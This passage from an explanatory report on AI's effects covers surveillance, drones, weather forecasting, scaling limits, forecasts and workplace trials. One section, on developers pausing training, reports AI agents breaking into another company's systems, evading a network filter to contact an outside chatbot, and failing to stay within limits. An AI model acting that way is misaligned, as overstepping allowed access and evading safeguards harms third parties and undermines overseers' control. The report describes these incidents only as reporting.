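The purchases also helped the industry. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of unrest released about ten more programs over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not depend mainly on AI, nor its AI industry on repression.

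Export data suggest how far the results might apply elsewhere. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to buy it from China after domestic unrest. These imports coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' institutions. But a government that is already becoming more repressive would also want more surveillance, so the imports may be more a symptom of the decline than a cause.

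### Drones in recent wars

Human pilots have flown most of the drones in recent wars by watching live video, so these wars are much better evidence about cheap cameras, motors and radio links than about machine learning.

In 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of Turkish and Israeli drones. Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied that war and those in Libya and Syria, and argued in *International Security* in 2022 that drones had succeeded mainly against weak or badly organised air defences. They disagreed with the many commentators who had announced a military revolution after Azerbaijan's victory.

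In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed in the war in Ukraine. They also estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets. The drones can fail this often and still cause most of the damage because they are cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

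The political effect so far has been closer to stalemate than to quick victory. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia captured about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, or 0.7% of Ukraine. Constant observation from the air makes it dangerous for either army to gather troops for an attack. But mines, artillery and trenches also make attacks harder, and nobody has convincingly separated their effect from that of drones. Stephen Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the fighting looked much like earlier wars between entrenched armies, although he was writing before drones did most of the damage.

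Automated guidance may matter more in future. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that it could raise the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are field estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, so they may describe the best cases. People still chose the targets, and Bondar found no fully autonomous weapons in regular use. In the best-known earlier case, a United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that drones in Libya had been set to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone in that way.

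Tucker and colleagues point out that wider access to a capability helps defenders as well as attackers, and that the net effect depends on which side improves faster. In Ukraine that balance has changed repeatedly within a few months, so results from one year are a poor guide to the next.

### Weather forecasts from stored observations

Weather forecasting is a civilian case in which accuracy is far better measured, because forecasters find out every day whether they were right. The traditional method divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Peter Bauer and colleagues calculated in 2015 that these forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade, thanks to faster computers, more satellites and better use of the observations. That is a good record for incremental improvement, and almost none of it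 came from machine learning.

The forecasters also produced excellent training data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has combined old observations with a physical model to reconstruct the world's weather hour by hour since 1940. Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network called GraphCast on 39 years of this record. It takes the weather now and six hours ago, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Repeating this step forty times, using each prediction as input for the next, gives a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

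GraphCast's team reported in *Science* in 2023 that the model beat ECMWF's main physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different quantities, heights and forecast lengths. The method was not very new, since Ryan Keisler, working alone in 2022, had trained a smaller network of the same general kind on a single graphics processor in less than a week. He would have found it much harder to produce data on this scale, which depended on decades of public spending on satellites, balloons and weather stations.

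Weather services adopted the new models quickly. ECMWF began running its own version alongside its physical model in February 2025. It reported that the new model was up to 20% better on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The American agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast, which was still worse than NOAA's physical model at predicting hurricane strength. In 2025, India's government sent monsoon forecasts made with such models to about 38 million farmers.

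The deployment lag was therefore about two years, much shorter than for driverless cars. Forecasters could run the old and new models side by side, compare them daily and keep the better one, and they needed no new equipment in the field.

The networks still depend on a physical model, which helped to reconstruct their training data and helps to estimate the current state of the atmosphere from which each forecast starts. Rare events are a further weakness. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from a network's training data, and in 2025 reported that it then failed to predict the most intense storms. It did better if its training data included strong storms from a different ocean. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found the same year that ECMWF's physical model was more accurate than leading networks for record-breaking heat, cold and wind.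 Forecasts of such extremes are often the ones that matter most, so there is a strong case for keeping both kinds of model.

### Which of these changes could be undone

Data-driven forecasting is far from the practically irreversible change that even the narrow level requires. The weather services still run their physical models and could rely on them again tomorrow, with somewhat less accurate forecasts and higher electricity costs.

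Machine learning is essential to surveillance, because cameras without it had no measurable effect on unrest. But governments with access to the same programs have made very different choices about using them. In 2019 San Francisco barred its own departments from using face recognition, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned most live use by police in public places. AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, part of a long-running study based at Stanford University, noted in 2021 that some companies had suspended their face-recognition services and described early moves in China to limit the technology. Some of the harm from errors also resulted from choices. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the harm from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition partly to untrained staff, poor photographs and a decision to use the system mainly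 in disproportionately non-white areas.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that whether surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology. But surveillance may also change the politics. Citizens who want the cameras gone may find it too dangerous to organise, even though the government could take them down if it wanted to. Their claim would be right if surveillance kept such governments in power for much longer than they would otherwise have lasted. Quarterly data on unrest over seven years can't settle whether it does, but they do suggest how it could.

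The change in warfare looks harder to reverse. The parts are cheap and widely sold, thousands of people know how to use them, and an army that gave up drones would be at a serious disadvantage against one that kept them. Drones have therefore probably met the narrow standard, but human pilots have done most of the work that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected AI to do. Their comparison with nuclear weapons also remains unproven, because nuclear weapons changed whether great powers were willing to fight each other, and there is no sign yet that drones have done so.

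## Forecasts: will improvement continue or stall

The systems in the case histories got better because developers kept giving them more compute, better data and more engineering. Forecasters who expect this improvement to stall have different reasons. Some think developers will run out of money, electricity, chips or data. Others think developers could get all of these, but that further gains will cost more than they are worth. Still others think existing methods cannot learn certain abilities at any scale. These claims need separate evidence, because a power shortage, for example, would stall improvement whether or not existing methods can learn to plan.

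### The largest training run by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at many American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
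| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The H100 is the Nvidia chip that most large training runs used in 2024. The last row exists because a network's layers have to run one after another, so beyond some point adding chips doesn't speed up training.

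Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. But the low estimates for power, chips and data are all below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so a run that large would be impossible if any one of the three matched its low estimate.

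The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts, including cooling. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected better chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, lower-precision arithmetic by 2 and longer training by 3, or 24 altogether. That leaves about 200 times Llama's power, roughly 6 gigawatts, which is nearly the capacity of America's largest power station, the Grand Coulee Dam. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolated to about 10 gigawatts, and a joint study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute gave a range of 4 to 16. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so it has enough electricity, but delivering so much of it to one customer would be difficult, since even aluminium smelters rarely use more than one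 gigawatt.

Construction has kept pace so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt and take about two years to build. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take roughly threefold growth a year from there, so the projection allows for some slowing. That is likely, because about a third of past growth came from training for longer, and Epoch AI thinks developers may reach the longest useful run around 2027.

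### Who would pay for it

Money may run short before electricity does. *AI in 2030* expected the hardware for the largest training cluster to cost about $200 billion, and argued that AI companies could afford this if their revenue kept tripling every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that growth can continue at this pace in the years after that. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Their computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, so part of their growth came from taking a larger share. If that share started at 20% and kept growing by a third every year, it would reach about 80% within five years. After that, the two companies could grow only about as fast as the total.

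For total computing power to grow fourfold a year, spending on new chips would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, because chip performance per dollar has recently improved by about 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI therefore calls the growth of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

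Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point. Companies that kept spending the same amount would still add to their stock of chips for years, and the chips would keep improving. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast. If AI has not had a transformative commercial success by 2027–2029, it predicts, compute will grow three to four times more slowly after that. Progress like that of the first six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years.

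This limit makes the argument for existing methods partly circular after about 2030. Compute can keep growing at its recent rate only if AI has already made the economy much larger, which is the argument's conclusion. Funding shows some early signs of strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year. Demand is still growing, though. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

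### How a similar warning fared

In 2022 CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warned that the growth of training compute could not last and that a slowdown "may have already begun". Training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. CSET thought developers would almost certainly not overcome all three problems well enough to keep compute growing at the previous decade's pace. It expected researchers to turn to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and had not needed record amounts of compute.

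Compute kept growing at about the same rate after 2020. A model from that year had used 600,000 times as much as a famous one from 2012, which is about fivefold growth a year. In 2018, OpenAI calculated that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. CSET was right about that faster pace, which developers never returned to. But investors paid for larger training runs, manufacturers made more chips, and engineers learned to run over 100,000 of them together. Most of the money went to general models, which CSET had expected to lose ground.

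That failure is only a weak reason to dismiss the current warning. In 2020 a record training run cost a few million dollars, and a large technology company could easily afford one that cost a hundred times more. AI investment is now almost 1% of world output, so it has less room to grow.

### Toby Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the best-developed case that gains will slow even if compute keeps growing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compared published curves for OpenAI's first reasoning models on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute at answer time raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute.

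Reinforcement learning still looked like good value because developers had started with so little of it. Suppose training on text costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs one. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 units to 110. Once both cost 100 units, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord thinks leading developers were close to this point in late 2025. Further gains would then have to come mainly from longer computation at answer time, which adds to the cost of every use of the model.

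In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord expected AI progress to slow only a little that year, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He added that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills with checkable answers, so test scores now exaggerate progress in other skills. His best-known figure, from the 80,000 Hours podcast, is that halving the error takes a million times as much compute. That figure needs more caution because the error includes an irreducible part, which more compute cannot remove.

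Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the argument's claim that high running costs will last. In April 2025 a small OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed five million, and the cost had fallen by about two-thirds. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability usually falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It acknowledges that this estimate may make small models trained on the answers of large ones look better than they are, because they tend to do better on tests than at work.

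Epoch AI also finds the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its chart, so Ord had to work from the slopes through a few points. Khatri and colleagues' improved recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, although their experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's. The factor of 10,000 may therefore describe an early version of the method.

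Another reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, accepts that only repeating the same thing would eventually stop producing progress, but notes that researchers have "come up with a new thing twice now". That is a good reason to expect progress to continue, but weak support for the view that existing methods are enough, because it relies on another new idea. Astral Codex Ten adds that the next idea could spread faster than the transformer did. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and developers already have the compute to try a new design at full size.

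Ord's forecast remains untested, because he did not expect much of a slowdown in 2026. Epoch AI's index of general ability shows none so far. It has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

### When the text runs out

*AI in 2030* estimates that the world's public human-written text amounts to between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in early 2025, and training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would use up the low estimate in 2026 and the high one in 2028. Pictures, video and sound could increase the supply about tenfold, but models still handle them less well than text.

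Developers can also have models write their own training data, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this took tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. OpenAI's models were already writing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, enough to match Qwen3's training set in a year. But without a way to check its answers, a model mostly repeats what it learned in training. Checking adds new information, and few subjects have a check as dependable as verifying a mathematical proof.

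For less tidy work, companies build practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. These are slow to build, and *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how an engineer at the start-up Mechanize may spend a week on one that corrects a single failure in a leading model. If such training carried over well to other tasks, developers would not need so many environments.

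Records from AI systems already in use would be more realistic, since they show what customers want and where the model makes mistakes, but many customers refuse to share them. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It suggests that AI companies could offer a high price for the records, or train a separate model that works only for the firm that supplied them.

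Forethought argues that progress would slow but not stop if training examples were scarce, if good ones were scarce, or if there were none at all for a particular skill. Once AI systems match human researchers, they could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their screens and surroundings for four months, which would give the AI over 300 years of experience in each job.

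The essay describes two sources of delay that would remain. Models learned the old techniques from textbooks and billions of lines of code, but new techniques arrive without either. And once AI surpasses the best people at a skill, developers can no longer improve the data by paying experts. Forethought expects each source of delay to lengthen every step of progress by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay would make them take 18, 9 and 4.5. Forethought thinks it unlikely that the delays would more than double the total time.

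This argument depends on automated researchers discovering a better way to learn, so it gives little reason to expect continued progress from existing methods alone. Forethought itself says that data shortages might significantly delay progress in the years before that discovery.

Reed doubts that a better learning method would solve the problem. He argues that for most jobs, the available text describes the work or gives advice but doesn't record the steps somebody took. The internet has millions of programs but nothing comparable for negotiating a deal, and even a method that learned a thousand times faster would still need data. Simulation would not help much either if nobody can tell whether the simulated result is good. Reed notes that even in programming, people who maintain real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular test. He concludes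 that AI will have to learn most work by doing it for real customers.

Forethought's recordings would answer part of this objection, because unrecorded data can still be recorded. They would show what an accountant or a manager did, but often not whether the decision was right. Reed's argument is strongest against AI that far exceeds people in every field. AI that only copied competent workers could still change society greatly if it were reliable.

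### LeCun, Marcus and the limits of the methods

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks transformed image recognition, thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence however large they get. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate over a long answer, as they do in a job with many steps. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the answer off course, under 1% of 5,000-token answers stay on course.

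His other main argument is that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. He therefore wants systems that learn to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen in the physical world.

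The first argument fails if a model can notice and correct its mistakes, as reasoning models often do over tens of thousands of tokens. The second treats all bytes as equally informative, although one frame of video is usually almost the same as the next. People blind from birth also learn to reason well. LeCun predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that even "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots answered such questions correctly soon afterwards. His case is more persuasive for robots, which need skills that people rarely write down.

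Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a small network trained to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even, so their last digit was always 0. When he gave it 1111, it answered 1110. A person would have inferred the rule "copy every digit", and Marcus believes machines need explicit rules and symbols to do the same reliably. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released, he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

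Developers have since reduced this weakness in two ways. They train models on such varied data that fewer situations are new to them, and they let models write and run programs, which apply a rule exactly. Marcus counts the second as support for his own view, since a program manipulates symbols. That is fair, but combining models with programs was an existing method by 2026, so its success also supports the claim that existing methods can go further. Both critics identified real weaknesses but underestimated how much models could do despite them.

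### What surveys of experts can settle

The survey that sceptics cite most is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that about 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The accompanying expert panel saw weaknesses in current systems, including in long-term planning, continual learning and memory of particular events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

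The survey question's wording limits what the result can show. AGI is a much higher standard than change on the scale of electricity, and "scaling up" may exclude the routine tuning that accompanies every larger model. The question also covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's headline suggests it covered only language models. Respondents gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can check how accurate they were.

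The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts it can score through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and about 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median panellist saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, the AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

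These dates cover every route to AGI, including new methods. The reasons experts gave in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) bear more directly on existing methods. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Most of those with high forecasts thought incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially with software that checks proofs. Those with low forecasts often thought the whole approach was incapable of it.

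Forecasting panels have a record of underestimating technical progress in AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially too cautious. But forecasters who underestimate test scores may still be right about how soon AI will change working life, or may even expect that change too soon.

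Question wording has also caused trouble. An early question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The answers were predicted shares and can't be read as probabilities, because someone certain that 60% of the panel would choose "slow" would answer 60% while being sure that "slow" would be the most common choice. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum explained the problem, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

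### Developers who chose to stop

*AI in 2030* warned that regulation or a change in investors' mood could break the trend even if every input was available. In 2026 two developers interrupted their own training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

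In September, after an agent in training evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its limits.

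The companies paused because their models were doing too much, so the pauses don't show that the methods had stopped improving. The pauses may also have little direct effect. Training compute doubles about every five months, so a two-week pause loses less than a tenth of a doubling. A longer halt would matter more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. If better control of agents requires a new idea, safety concerns could limit the use of existing methods before compute or data does.

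### AI systems that do AI research

Automated research could instead speed progress up beyond the trend. It would also change the question, because machines built with existing methods might supply the missing ideas. The argument would then be that society can change without a further breakthrough by people.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Anthropic said the same month that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so the figures need independent confirmation. The best outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), is small and less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues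 gave Claude agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Even very good automated researchers might not start a lasting acceleration, because easy discoveries tend to come first. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling the total research ever done doubles software efficiency $r$ times, then

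$$\text{growth rate of } S \propto S^{\,1-1/r}$$

When $r$ is above 1, better software speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With $r = 1.2$, the next two take about 5.3 and 4.8 months. With $r = 0.6$, they take about 9.5 and 15 months, so progress slows even though machines do all the research.

Nobody knows $r$ to that precision. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 analysis, which includes both outcomes. Forethought adds in its essay on data that software might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve $r$ and could well prevent the acceleration. This is a serious possibility because Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the transformer's advantage grew with model size.

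In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, using data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could replace computing power fairly easily. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to study the best AI models, the two had to grow together. If the second version is right, automated research will speed up the search for new ideas but will still depend on the same supply of money, electricity and chips.

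## Workplace trials and tests on real jobs

Since 2020, economists have tested how much AI tools help people at work by giving a tool to some workers and comparing them with others who don't have it. Developers and research groups have also given models whole assignments and compared the results with a professional's work.

### Trials with earlier models

Four well-known early studies of AI tools all found gains. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed customer-support agents. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) ran an online writing experiment. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested staff of the Boston Consulting Group. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2024) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Later models have replaced all the tools used in these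 studies.

| Study | Workers | Tool | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 customer-support agents | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 graduates in office professions | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 management consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 25% faster on tasks that suited the model |
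| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks finished |

The customer-support study tested an assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. For example, if agents who get it in November go from 2.0 problems solved an hour to 2.4, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.1, the assistant's estimated effect is 0.3 problems an hour, or 15%. This method works only if both groups would have changed equally without the assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by roughly 30%, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The best agents likely benefited less because the assistant had learned from their chats, so its suggestions added little to what they already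 knew.

Noy and Zhang chose at random who could use ChatGPT, which is a stronger design, but their tasks were more artificial. Participants spent 20 to 30 minutes writing something like a press release or a short report, and needed no knowledge of a particular employer or client. Other professionals graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave consultants a business problem they chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Those with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without it. The average effect of a tool therefore depends a lot on which tasks the researchers pick. The estimate for software developers is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

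### The developers who slowed down

METR's trial of early 2025 had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks on which they could use it took 19% longer (confidence interval 2 to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

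A fairly capable tool can waste time for the same reason that checking and correcting a poor machine translation can cost more than hiring a translator. If a task takes $H$ hours by hand, it takes $R$ hours to instruct the AI and check its attempt, and the attempt is usable with probability $w$, then trying the AI first takes on average

$$R + (1-w)H$$

Using the AI saves time only if $w$ is greater than $R/H$. If a task takes one hour by hand ($H$) and instructing and checking the AI takes half an hour ($R$), a tool that succeeds 44% of the time ($w$) raises the average time to 1.06 hours. Developers who know their code well have a small $H$, so the AI has to succeed more often to be worth trying.

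METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (the interval is 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. The original group's result changed a lot from the first trial, but METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much the tools had improved.

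The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR offered $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made this worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

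A trial can miss most of a tool's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length, and AI might save 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three, for an average saving of 18.5%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 5%.

Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the earlier one, that they misjudge their own speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people do a lot of extra work that they would not have bothered with before, and that is worth less than their usual work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered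 the first trial. The effect in early 2026 was probably positive for many developers, but neither the trial nor the survey gives a reliable figure.

### GDPval and work from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to test models on a wide range of office work. OpenAI chose 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 assignments based on their own work, and each assignment went through at least three reviews. An assignment takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and international standards.

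For 220 of the assignments, people from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional, and chose the better one or called it a tie. A comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The graders may sometimes have recognised a model by its style, and different experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

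When ties are common, a model that wins or ties about half of its comparisons with professionals is still behind them. Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons and tied 21%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). If two equally good professionals tied that often, each would win or tie about 60% of the time. GPT-5.2, at 71%, was ahead of the professionals, while Claude Opus 4.1, with a similar share of ties, was clearly behind them.

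The latest published score of this kind is 84.9%, for GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Newer models are harder to compare with people. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used a variant called GDPval-AA, which ranks models against one another and so gives no win rate against professionals. Claude Opus 5 later scored 1,861 points on that scale, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omitted GDPval and reported results from another test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam, where Astra scored 59.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6%.

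### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a harder test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already sold through the website Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural drawings, product designs, music and data analysis. The freelancers reported averages of 28.9 hours and $633 per project, although half the projects cost $200 or less.

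A model gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The model succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work and the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. When the test launched in October 2025, the best system, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8%).

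| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the work | Assignments written for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical result | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest best score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

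The last row compares the same model on both tests, and the gap between its scores shows how much the choice of work matters. The type of work explains this gap better than the length of the projects, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on its test did not fall as human working time rose. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker with images and other media than with text. The Remote Labor Index also excluded projects that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as work on the hidden parts of a website's software, which left out some of the programming that models do well.

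Many projects also need several files that fit together. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), the common failures were poor quality (45.6% of failed projects), incomplete work (35.7%) and inconsistency (14.8%), such as a house that changed shape between drawings. Some projects failed in more than one of these ways. The early successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Neither score is a good estimate of the share of jobs that AI can do, because GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, and the RLI excludes projects that need contact with the client.

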